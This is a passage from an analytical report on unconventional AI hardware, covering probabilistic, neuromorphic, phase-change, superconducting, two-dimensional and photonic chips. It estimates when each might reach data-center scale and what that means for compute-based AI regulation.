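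These models differ a lot from ordinary ones. In the version adapted to Z1, each output depends on only four inputs instead of thousands, and the weights have only 4 bits. An FPGA, which Extropic's estimates include, does the steps that the p-bits can't. The system also has to average many random samples to get a usable number, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. For a p-bit that is 1 about half the time, an error of 1% takes about 2,500 independent samples, or at least 50 microseconds at 50 million updates a second. Several p-bits can produce samples in parallel, but then the chip holds a smaller part of the model.

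Extropic trained the models at various sizes and found that performance improved steadily with size, as it does for ordinary transformers. It published the weights of one model, so others can check its output quality. The energy advantage will be harder to check until a laboratory has a working Z1.

Extropic's Z1 chip looks relatively easy to manufacture. It measures less than 12 mm a side and uses an older process with spare capacity. Extropic plans a cluster with a billion p-bits in 2027, which would need about 3,700 chips. A 300 mm wafer holds around 430 chips of this size, so nine wafers would be enough if all the chips worked. Extropic still needs working Z1 chips, the boards and networks to connect them, and models worth running on them. Customers can have early access to Z1 sticks, cards and clusters in 2027.

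In July 2026, Extropic signed a non-binding letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, partly to make a revised chip, Z1.5, at an American foundry (Extropic, 2026). The company has already had two variants of X0 made and tested at different fabs, which is good evidence that its p-bits do not depend on one factory's process.

Two other companies in this area are at earlier stages or have published less. Normal Computing first built a circuit of eight coupled electrical oscillators that could invert small matrices, and then announced the tape-out of its first chip, CN101, in August 2025. Unconventional AI, which the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao started in 2025 to design computers around the physics of their circuits, raised $475 million that December, when it had no hardware to show. That was about twenty times what Snowcap raised in its first funding round for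 superconducting chips.

### Group two: digital neuromorphic chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's use of brief, intermittent pulses to communicate between neurons. Each artificial neuron adds up incoming pulses and sends one of its own when the total passes a threshold. Parts of the network that receive no pulses use very little energy, so this design works best for signals that rarely change, such as sound from a microphone used to detect a spoken word or video of an empty corridor.

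IBM's neuromorphic TrueNorth chip of 2014 had a million artificial neurons and used about 70 milliwatts. Intel built the largest neuromorphic system announced in the United States, Hala Point, for Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips with a total of 1.15 billion neurons and uses at most 2.6 kilowatts. These are research machines. Commercial neuromorphic chips are for small devices. BrainChip began production shipments of one in 2026, according to Design & Reuse's *BrainChip Announces Commercial Availability and Production Shipments of AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processors*. BrainChip specifies that the chip performs 0.8 trillion operations a second at under 0.3 watts, so matching an H100's peak 8-bit speed would take about 2,500 chips.

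Neuromorphic chips use ordinary digital CMOS, so no manufacturing step is missing. They are closer to volume manufacturing than anything else in group two, but for a market other than data centers. The chips save energy when parts of a model are inactive, and a language model uses nearly all its weights for every token, so there is little to save. Before data centers would buy neuromorphic chips in quantity, somebody would have to train large models that communicate in sparse pulses and perform as well as transformers.

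### Group three: resistive and phase-change memory

Arrays of resistive or phase-change memory do the same analog arithmetic as flash but use different cells. In a resistive memory, a voltage builds or breaks a thin conducting path through an insulator. In a phase-change memory, pulses of heat switch a small piece of material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a glassy one, which does not. Intermediate states represent intermediate weights. The cells keep their weights without power. They can also sit among the wires above the transistors, so a chip could hold many more weights than with SRAM.

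IBM trained a network with 165,000 phase-change weights in 2014. In 2023 it published results for a 14 nm chip with 64 arrays of 256 by 256 weights, or about 4.2 million weights. The chip classified small color photographs with 92.8% accuracy. Its measured efficiency for matrix multiplications reached up to 9.8 trillion operations per joule, including the energy used by its converters. That is several times better than an H100 at the same precision, but it excludes the memory and processing that a complete language model would need outside the arrays. Holding Llama 3.1 8B would take about 1,900 of these chips.

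Chipmakers already have experience making these cells for digital storage. TSMC and others offer resistive memory, and Intel sold phase-change memory in large numbers before giving it up in 2022. An analog weight is harder to store than a bit because it needs dozens of distinguishable levels instead of two, and those levels must stay stable across millions of cells. In a phase-change cell, the resistance of the glassy state slowly rises, so the weight drifts over hours and days. Manufacturers still lack a process that makes uniform, stable cells for analog use at commercial yield.

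*Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips* describes photonic processors that also hold their weights in phase-change material, with each color of light passing through its own cell. These processors don't need to reload their weights as often, and using phase-change material moves them from group two to group three.

### Group three: superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current with no resistance when it is cold enough. Superconducting logic uses a switch called a Josephson junction, which is two superconductors with a very thin barrier between them. A current makes electrons jump through the barrier, and circuits use this effect to compute (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A junction can switch within a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and uses very little energy. Juri Matisoo at IBM demonstrated such a switch in the mid-1960s. IBM then spent years on a superconducting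 computer but stopped in 1983, when silicon chips were improving quickly and IBM still lacked a good superconducting memory.

Cooling takes back much of the saving. Removing 1 watt of heat at 4.5 kelvins and releasing it at room temperature (300 kelvins) takes at least

(300 − 4.5) / 4.5 ≈ 66 watts

and real refrigerators need several times as much, often a few hundred watts. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a new memory that stores a bit in a single superconducting whirlpool of current. Flipping it takes an estimated five times the energy that physics requires, and its makers claim a million-fold advantage over today's chips. If the refrigerator used 300 watts for each watt removed, the advantage would fall to about 3,300. That would still be enormous, but it is for one bit, without the circuits that read it or the cables that connect the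 cold chip to the warm world.

The best recent progress is in manufacturing. Older processes for superconducting circuits use niobium, with features of 250 nm on 200 mm wafers, and the finished layers cannot withstand more than 200 °C. Imec uses niobium-titanium nitride, which survives more than 420 °C and works on 300 mm wafers with features of 50 nm, according to a talk published by Superconductivity News Forum (2026). This makes it much easier to use a modern fab's ordinary machines. By September 2026 imec had shrunk the lines to 30 nm, and *Imec scales NbTiN superconducting circuits to 30nm* (Adhimi, 2026) gives a design density of 3.8 million junctions per square centimeter. Intel's 90 nm memory test chip of 2002 had about 300 million transistors in the same area, or about 80 transistors for each junction in imec's design.

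Snowcap Compute, which started in June 2025 with $23 million, wants to build AI processors with this technology. Its founders include two scientists who worked on superconducting chips at imec. The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025) reports that the company expects about 25 times the performance per watt of the best existing chips, including cooling. If refrigeration uses 300 watts for each watt of heat removed, the cold chip itself would have to be around 7,500 times as efficient as those chips. Snowcap has not published measurements to support its projection.

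Snowcap says it can use standard fabs. eeNews Europe's *Snowcap raises 23m for super cooled computing* adds that the process needs no "exotic materials", but The Star reports that it needs niobium-titanium nitride and depends on Brazil and Canada for key ingredients. The two reports may differ only in what they count as exotic. A foundry would still have to add the material and the junctions to its production line. Snowcap planned its first basic chip for the end of 2026, with complete systems later. A second company, Great Sky, announced a partnership with imec on superconducting AI chips on December 1.

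Superconducting logic still needs denser circuits, a large memory that works at very low temperatures, and a foundry that will make both in volume. Test chips would resolve only part of the density problem and neither of the other two.

### Group three: transistors of two-dimensional materials

Some materials form sheets only one molecule thick. A sheet of molybdenum disulfide, a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulfur, is less than a nanometer thick but conducts well enough to serve as a transistor's channel. A gate can easily control a channel this thin, as it does a thin fin. Chips made with these materials would compute as chips do now, but with transistors that are smaller or leak less current.

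A group at the Swiss university EPFL demonstrated a good transistor of this kind in 2011. In 2025, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a simple 32-bit processor from about 5,900 of them. It could run basic programs, but at a tiny fraction of a modern chip's speed. The same year, a group at Penn State built a computer that uses one material for its NMOS transistors and another for its PMOS transistors. Neither machine ran AI models, so there are no energy figures to compare.

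The possible gain is also limited. Lightmatter points out that the wires between computing elements use about half of the energy, so replacing silicon transistors with carbon nanotubes could at most double the efficiency of computing. Lightmatter has an interest in making rivals look less promising, but its arithmetic is right. The same argument applies to two-dimensional materials, unless smaller transistors also shorten the wires.

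Manufacturers would have to grow nearly perfect sheets across a whole 300 mm wafer, connect metal to them without adding too much resistance, and deposit an insulator on a surface that bonds poorly with other materials. These transistors are the most similar of all the candidates to the FinFET and the gate-all-around transistor, which had to replace the switch in every chip.

### Shipped and announced

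The table keeps plans and estimates separate from hardware that customers or outside users have received. A dash means a chip needs no new manufacturing step, only customers, software and volume.

| Group | Kind | First demonstration | Shipped or working by late 2026 | Announced or estimated | Missing manufacturing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Digital in-memory computing | Toronto, 1992 | d-Matrix cards on sale; IBM research rack runs 8-billion-weight models | larger systems | – |
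| One | Hardwired weights | Taalas, 2026 | test chip runs Llama 3.1 8B | HC2; use beside AMD's GPUs | first product in volume |
| Two | Analog in SRAM or flash | Intel, 1989 | small products from Mythic | EnCharge's efficiency in 8.25 watts | uniform large arrays |
| Two | Photonic processors | Stanford, 1978 | Q.ANT machines at a few sites; Lightmatter research processor | Q.ANT's commercial systems, second half of 2027 | affordable packages with lasers and control chips |
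| Two | Thermodynamic and probabilistic chips | Purdue and Tohoku, 2019 | dozens of Extropic desktop systems | Z1 in 2027; 100-fold energy saving | working chips and boards at scale |
| Two | Digital neuromorphic chips | IBM, 2014 | BrainChip in production for small devices | – | – |
| Three | Resistive and phase-change arrays | IBM, 2014 | research chips with millions of weights | – | stable analog cells at commercial yield |
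| Three | Superconducting logic | IBM, mid-1960s | imec test circuits | Snowcap's first chip, end of 2026; 25-fold gain | dense circuits and cold memory on a foundry line |
| Three | Two-dimensional transistors | EPFL, 2011 | processor with about 5,900 transistors | – | even films, contacts and insulators on 300 mm wafers |

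## When could unconventional AI hardware reach data-center scale?

No unconventional AI hardware is close to data-center scale, so any date for its arrival has to be built up from parts:

date = manufacturable demonstration + years to volume manufacturing + years of ramp

This date assumes that the hardware succeeds, and the chance of success is estimated separately. In the middle cases below, chips with hardwired weights reach data-center scale in 2032, photonic processors in 2038 and superconducting chips in 2047. Their chances of ever reaching that scale are roughly 25%, 7% and 3%, respectively.

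### Why an early first demonstration doesn't help much

Stanford researchers computed with light in 1978, and IBM had a superconducting switch in the mid-1960s. The eleven successful technologies took a median of 18 years to get from first demonstration to volume manufacturing. At that pace, optical and superconducting computing would both have reached volume manufacturing decades ago.

Subtracting the years since a technology's first demonstration from the usual development time doesn't give a reliable estimate of the time remaining, because people spent few of those years working towards a product. IBM gave up on its superconducting computer in 1983, and imec's present circuits use a different material from IBM's. A technology gets closer to manufacturing as people solve its problems, and those can go unsolved for decades after the device is first described.

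A long wait is also a bad sign. Suppose that 20% of laboratory devices eventually reach volume manufacturing and that they take as long as the eleven successes did. Only three of the eleven took more than 30 years. For a device that has already waited 30 years, the chance of ever arriving is then

(0.2 × 3/11) / (0.2 × 3/11 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

The 20% figure is invented, but the chance falls for any starting value below 100%. New tools or a new need can still revive an old idea, as they did for gate-all-around transistors. The estimates below therefore start from a manufacturable demonstration.

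### Three worked examples

Data-center scale here means 250,000 installed accelerators, which would use half a gigawatt at 2 kW each. Growing from the first 1,000 accelerators to that number takes eight doublings. This would take four years at two doublings a year, eight years at one, and eleven years at 0.7, the rate at which CoWoS packaging grew before 2023.

Taalas's hardwired chip is an example of group one. Its HC1 test chip of February 2026 was already manufacturable. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* reports that the HC1 cost about $30 million to develop and that Taalas planned to deploy its successor this winter. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), a new chip usually takes two to three years to develop.

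A strong company can be quicker. OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom took nine months to go from the first design of their Jalapeño processor to tape-out (OpenAI, 2026). Samples were running in the laboratory by June 2026, and the companies planned the first deployment for the end of the year. Jalapeño is a conventional digital chip with a huge customer waiting for it, so a hardwired chip is unlikely to do better. The early case allows one year to reach volume manufacturing and two years of ramp-up, about as long as Nvidia's H100 took.

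For photonic processors, in group two, the starting point is the package Lightmatter described in 2025. The early case uses the schedule of Neurophos, a Texas company developing a different photonic chip. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Neurophos plans a pilot with a Norwegian data-center operator in 2027, its first complete systems in early 2028 and larger production later that year. The middle case uses the median of five years from the manufacturable demonstration, and the late case uses the 13 years that the FinFET and EUV took.

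Superconducting logic, in group three, has no manufacturable demonstration yet, and Snowcap's first basic chip would not count as one. The demonstration dates in the table are therefore guesses. The time from demonstration to volume manufacturing is five years in the early case (the median), seven in the middle case (the mean) and 13 in the late case (the time EUV took).

| Example | Case | Manufacturable demonstration | Years to volume manufacturing | Years of ramp | Data-center scale |
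|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights | early | 2026 | 1 | 2 | 2029 |
| Hardwired weights | middle | 2026 | 2 | 4 | 2032 |
| Hardwired weights | late | 2026 | 3 | 8 | 2037 |
| Photonic processors | early | 2025 | 3 | 4 | 2032 |
| Photonic processors | middle | 2025 | 5 | 8 | 2038 |
| Photonic processors | late | 2025 | 13 | 11 | 2049 |
| Superconducting logic | early | 2028 | 5 | 4 | 2037 |
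| Superconducting logic | middle | 2032 | 7 | 8 | 2047 |
| Superconducting logic | late | 2040 | 13 | 11 | 2064 |

Chip counts overstate the scale of deployments that use low-power chips. At 200 watts each, 250,000 of Taalas's HC1 chips would use only 50 megawatts. Reaching 500 megawatts would take more than three further doublings of the number of chips.

The next table shows how many years the estimated date shifts when one input changes from its early value to its late value and the others stay the same.

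| Example | Date of demonstration | Years to volume manufacturing | Years of ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Photonic processors | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Superconducting logic | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The timeline for hardwired chips depends most on how quickly production ramps up, which depends mainly on how many customers want them. For photonic processors, it depends most on whether they take five years to reach volume manufacturing, as most of the successful technologies did, or 13. For superconducting logic, the largest uncertainty is when anyone will build a manufacturable processor.

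### The chance of success

To reach data-center scale, the hardware has to work at commercial yield, beat the GPUs on sale at the time by enough to make customers switch, and attract enough money to finish scaling up production. The percentages below are rough judgments. Each assumes the previous condition is met, and someone else could reasonably halve several of them.

| Example | Works at commercial yield | Beats GPUs by enough | Completes the ramp | Overall |
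|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardwired weights | 90% | 40% | 70% | 25% |
| Photonic processors | 60% | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| Superconducting logic | 25% | 30% | 40% | 3% |

Beating GPUs is the hardest step for the first two, partly because GPUs keep improving. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared three generations of Nvidia's systems, about three years apart. Operations per joule rose 2.7-fold from the first to the second and 1.8-fold from the second to the third. If GPUs keep gaining 1.8-fold every three years, they will be about 13 times as efficient in 2038 as in 2025. A photonic processor that arrives in the middle case would need to improve by slightly more than that to match them, because Lightmatter's package started slightly behind. Snowcap's projected 25-fold advantage would last until about 2041, six years before its middle case. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect GPU progress to slow, which would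 make GPUs easier to beat.

A new chip may also speed up only part of the work. Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, apply a rule known as Amdahl's law. If the new chip can take over a share *x* of the running time, then

maximum speedup = 1 / (1 − *x*)

If a chip takes over 80% of a job's running time, the whole job can become at most five times as fast, even if the chip is infinitely fast. A tenfold speedup requires the chip to take over at least 90%. Energy savings are limited in the same way.

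Small prototypes can hide the time it takes to move data in and out of a chip. Aifer and colleagues cite chips for a particular kind of optimization problem that were over 1,000 times as fast as ordinary processors on problems with 1,440 variables. On larger problems, such prototypes often lose much of this advantage because moving the data takes too long. Many of the paper's contributors work at Normal Computing, which is developing chips of this kind, so they had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

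Hardwired chips have a different weakness, which is that each one runs only a single model. Hooker reports that specialized hardware makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years, and AI companies replace their best models far sooner than that.

The overall chance is that of reaching data-center scale at any time. If the middle date of 2038 is as likely to be too early as too late, photonic processors have about a 3.6% chance of reaching that scale by then.

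### Published forecasts and company targets

The most detailed forecast for photonic processors comes from Yole Group, a French market research firm. In *The race for high-performance computing*, based on its 2024 reports, the firm expected the first shipments in 2027 or 2028 and nearly a million units in use by 2034. In a separate summary, it expected custom systems first, general sales from 2028 and early adopters from 2029.

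Yole's growth rate of 101% a year means that volume roughly doubles each year, as in past ramps. Working backwards at that rate gives about 7,500 units in 2027 and 250,000 in 2032. Yole's forecast matches the early case above because its higher starting volume offsets its slower growth.

These machines would be modest, at roughly $2,700 per unit based on Yole's $2.7 billion valuation of the 2034 market. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the price of an H100 at $30,000 to $40,000, so $2.7 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 of them. The research firm Omdia expects more than 20 million data-center accelerators to ship in 2028 alone, according to Semiconductor Today's *Photon Bridge raises €10m to tackle AI's emerging laser bottleneck*.

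The forecast has had a mixed record so far. European supercomputing centers have already bought machines from Q.ANT, so shipments started earlier than Yole expected. But Yole also noted that Celestial AI and Lightelligence were turning from optical computing to connections between chips, as Lightmatter has. Together, the three companies had raised about $1.47 billion. Even *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), a sympathetic account of the field, says it is unclear when and how optical computing will produce a lasting advantage in a complete system.

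In 2025, Q.ANT's chief executive, Michael Förtsch, spoke of bringing photonic computing into the mainstream by 2030 (Optics & Photonics News, *German Supercomputing Center Deploys World's First Photonic AI Processor*). The company's pilot line can make up to 1,000 wafers a year (Optica, *Q.ANT and IMS CHIPS Launch Production of High-Performance AI Chips*). If each wafer yielded 50 good processors, a number chosen only for illustration, the line could make up to 50,000 a year, so the number of wafers may not be the main obstacle. In September 2026, the company appointed a new head of hardware whose job includes getting the processors ready for production (Q.ANT, 2026).

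In *Executive interview* (Harold, 2026), Förtsch said that Q.ANT's pilot line produces a new chip every three months, which is quick, and that the process can run in a 1990s fab with 90 nm equipment. Q.ANT wants other manufacturers to license the process. But Förtsch said that GPUs are still better for large matrix multiplications, which are most of what today's language models do. Q.ANT hopes programmers will adopt new methods that use more complicated functions to reduce the amount of data. In one image-generation example, Förtsch claimed a 50-fold reduction.

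Most of the available dates for thermodynamic computing come from the companies developing it. ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, says Normal Computing began its project with the agency in October 2024 and created its first chip, CN101, in June 2025. Normal Computing planned a second chip for 2026 and a third for late 2027 or early 2028. TBPN Digest's *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung to build thermodynamic AI chips* (2026), an interview summary, gives 2030 as the company's internal target for production readiness. That would be five years after CN101, the same as the historical median.

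However, Normal intended to spend most of the $50 million on expanding its chip-design software business, according to Goldman (2026) in *Normal Computing raises $50M from Samsung Catalyst*. Goldman adds that a modern AI chip can cost more than $500 million to develop before any units ship.

In December 2025, Unconventional AI's founder, Naveen Rao, also wanted a manufacturable chip within five years. He planned to spend the company's money on repeated chip builds, with a staff of only 80 to 100 (TBPN Digest's *Naveen Rao's Unconventional AI raises $475M seed* (2025)). The company's first public result, in June 2026, was a software simulation of a chip that generates images. The Next Web reported that the company had given no date for commercial hardware.

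EUV's history suggests that meeting such targets may take longer than planned. The 2006 forecast for EUV was the most accurate of the five in the earlier table, but the actual wait was still almost twice as long as expected. The last column below lengthens the wait implied by today's targets in the same proportion.

| Company | Target | When set | Date with EUV's slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurophos | larger production in late 2028 | January 2026 | 2031 |
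| Q.ANT | mainstream use by 2030 | July 2025 | 2034 |
| Normal Computing | ready for production in 2030 | March 2026 | 2034 |
| Unconventional AI | manufacturable chip in about 2030 | December 2025 | 2035 |

None of these targets is data-center scale. A ramp of four to eleven years would still follow.

Research roadmaps are more cautious and mostly describe steps without giving dates. Aifer and colleagues expect that chips that compute with physical effects will first show an advantage on particular tasks, then grow to a useful size, and finally work alongside GPUs in complete systems with easy-to-use software. Most published devices are still small, so the field is somewhere between the first two steps. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) describes in-memory and neuromorphic computing as closer to being realized than other unconventional approaches but says they need a major effort to reach industrial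 scale. *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) lists the obstacles for photonics as converting between light and electricity, keeping devices stable when temperatures change, and manufacturing them uniformly.

### Is 0.3% by 2043 still reasonable?

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that a successor to the silicon transistor would be running advanced AI at scale by 2043. They multiplied three figures:

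- a 20% chance that by about 2035 somebody invents a mass-manufacturable device that does each operation for less money and less energy than the transistor
- a 5% chance that such a device is more than ten times better
- a 30% chance that manufacturers can then scale it up within 5 to 15 years

The product is 0.3%. It applies to superconducting logic and optical computing, but not to hardwired chips or Extropic's p-bits, which are made of ordinary transistors.

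Events since 2023 give little reason to change the 20% estimate. Imec has shrunk superconducting circuits and Lightmatter has built a complete photonic package, but neither has shown a complete system with lower cost and energy per operation than a GPU. One of the essay's arguments is now weaker. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treated the lack of investment as the least ambiguous evidence against new devices, but investors have since put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies such as Unconventional AI. Much of that money is going into designs that still use silicon.

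The 5% looks too low, and something like 20% seems more reasonable. A device based on different physics will probably either fail to beat the transistor or beat it by a wide margin. A superconducting chip that overcame its cooling overhead, for example, could easily end up far ahead. This change rests only on an argument about physics, because nobody has yet measured a tenfold gain on a complete AI workload.

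The 30% figure may also be too low. OpenAI's order for 750 megawatts of Cerebras machines shows that a customer will now commit billions of dollars to a small company's unusual chip. But TSMC makes Cerebras's wafers with an existing process, which it could not use for a superconducting chip, so raising the figure to 50% is generous.

With both changes, the chance becomes 20% × 20% × 50%, or 2%. That is almost seven times the original estimate but still very low. The 2% also covers every possible successor to the transistor, while the superconducting example above covers only one.

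Experts quoted in the essay were similarly doubtful about replacing the transistor by 2047. Suman Datta of Georgia Tech expected switches to keep using the field effect, in which a gate's voltage controls the current. Ann Kelleher, who then ran technology development at Intel, expected gate-all-around transistors to last at least another 20 years. They were talking about computing in general, so their views apply less to a chip that only runs AI.

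### Why this time might be faster, or slower

AI companies now spend far more than any earlier customer for new chips, so unconventional hardware could take less time to reach volume manufacturing than past technologies did. But money speeds up the production ramp more than the stages before it, and the spending also improves GPUs, which makes it harder for other hardware to compete.

Investors can also shift their money to whatever sells soonest. Compound Semiconductor's *Photonics at the speed of AI* cites a 2026 Yole forecast that revenue from the optical engines in co-packaged optics will grow from $0.6 billion in 2026 to $112.1 billion in 2031. The 2031 figure is about 40 times Yole's figure for optical processors in 2034. A photonics engineer looking for a well-funded project will probably end up working on optical connections rather than optical computing, though the same factories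 and lasers might later make optical computing cheaper.

An AI chip does not have to replace the silicon in phones and cars. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a specialized AI chip for existing data centers is the most likely route for a new device, because it needs only one line of products and one set of software. They still consider this route extremely unlikely, partly because a niche product would not get the economies of scale that make silicon cheap.

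That reply is weaker now because a market of 20 million accelerators a year is large enough to support specialized factories. Hardwired, analog and p-bit chips can also be made in existing fabs and share their economies of scale, so the objection largely holds for groups one and two. The objection is weaker for superconducting logic, because someone still has to pay for a new production line before the first sale.

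Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also compare silicon's progress to a ladder. Early transistors were expensive and poor, but customers bought them anyway, and the income paid for the next improvement. A newcomer has no market for bad transistors and has to reach silicon's present level on investors' money alone. Q.ANT's supercomputing customers and BrainChip's small devices suggest that some early markets still exist, but they are narrow. Research centers also buy a few machines for different reasons than a cloud company would have for buying 100,000.

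The estimates here leave out years when nobody needed the technology, since those years could account for most of the long lags. Data centers do need cheaper and more efficient computing now, but that need isn't specific to unconventional hardware. GPUs are still improving, whereas flat transistors had stopped improving when chipmakers adopted the FinFET.

Studying only successful technologies understates the risk that a new one will fail. Hooker describes specialized machines from the 1980s and 1990s that disappeared, including a 1991 analog neural-network chip. Some were promising, but each new version required expensive custom silicon, and there were too few customers to cover the cost. Thinking Machines, which made a highly parallel computer called the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial military research funding ran out. Neural networks eventually succeeded on GPUs, which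 engineers had designed for graphics.

The median lags exclude those machines because they never reached volume manufacturing. Today's companies are less likely to fail for the same reasons, because they have better funding and a real market for neural networks. Hooker's account also suggests a different risk. Today's models developed around the GPU's strengths, so a chip with different strengths, such as Q.ANT's or Extropic's, needs new models as well as new customers.

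AI-assisted research also makes the timeline uncertain. OpenAI says its models sped up parts of Jalapeño's design, and similar help could let researchers demonstrate a new device sooner. It would do less to shorten the months that wafers spend in a fab.

### How much notice would governments get?

Some rules for AI depend on counting chips or operations. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Hardware that does much more with each chip or watt, or that does not perform such operations, could make these counts misleading. The lag between laboratory demonstration and volume manufacturing suggests how long governments would have to adjust their rules.

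In the early cases, a government that reacted to the manufacturable demonstration would have three years before hardwired chips reached data-center scale, seven for photonic processors and nine for superconducting logic. A government that waited for volume manufacturing would have four years each for photonic processors and superconducting logic but two for hardwired chips, and writing and passing a law can easily take two years.

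Group one therefore gives the least notice. Jalapeño's first deployment was planned for only about six months after its public unveiling. Group one chips are also the hardest to detect in advance, because they are made in the same fabs as other chips and need no new factory or unusual material. A superconducting chip, by contrast, would need a special production line and large refrigerators, both of which take years to build and are hard to hide.

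Hardwired chips would also escape a training threshold because they run finished models and cannot train new ones. A company could use them to run many more copies of a model for the same electricity without adding to its training total. A rule that counts chips would catch them only if it also measured what each chip can do, since one HC1 produces far more tokens for a single user than one H200.

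The p-bits in a probabilistic chip produce random samples, and there is no obvious number of floating-point operations that equals one sample. Instead of counting operations, regulators could measure how much useful output a system produces or how much electricity it uses, but a fixed limit on electricity would allow more computation as chips became more efficient. Regulators probably have enough time to work out a better measure for photonic and probabilistic hardware, but for hardwired chips they have only until 2029 in the early case.
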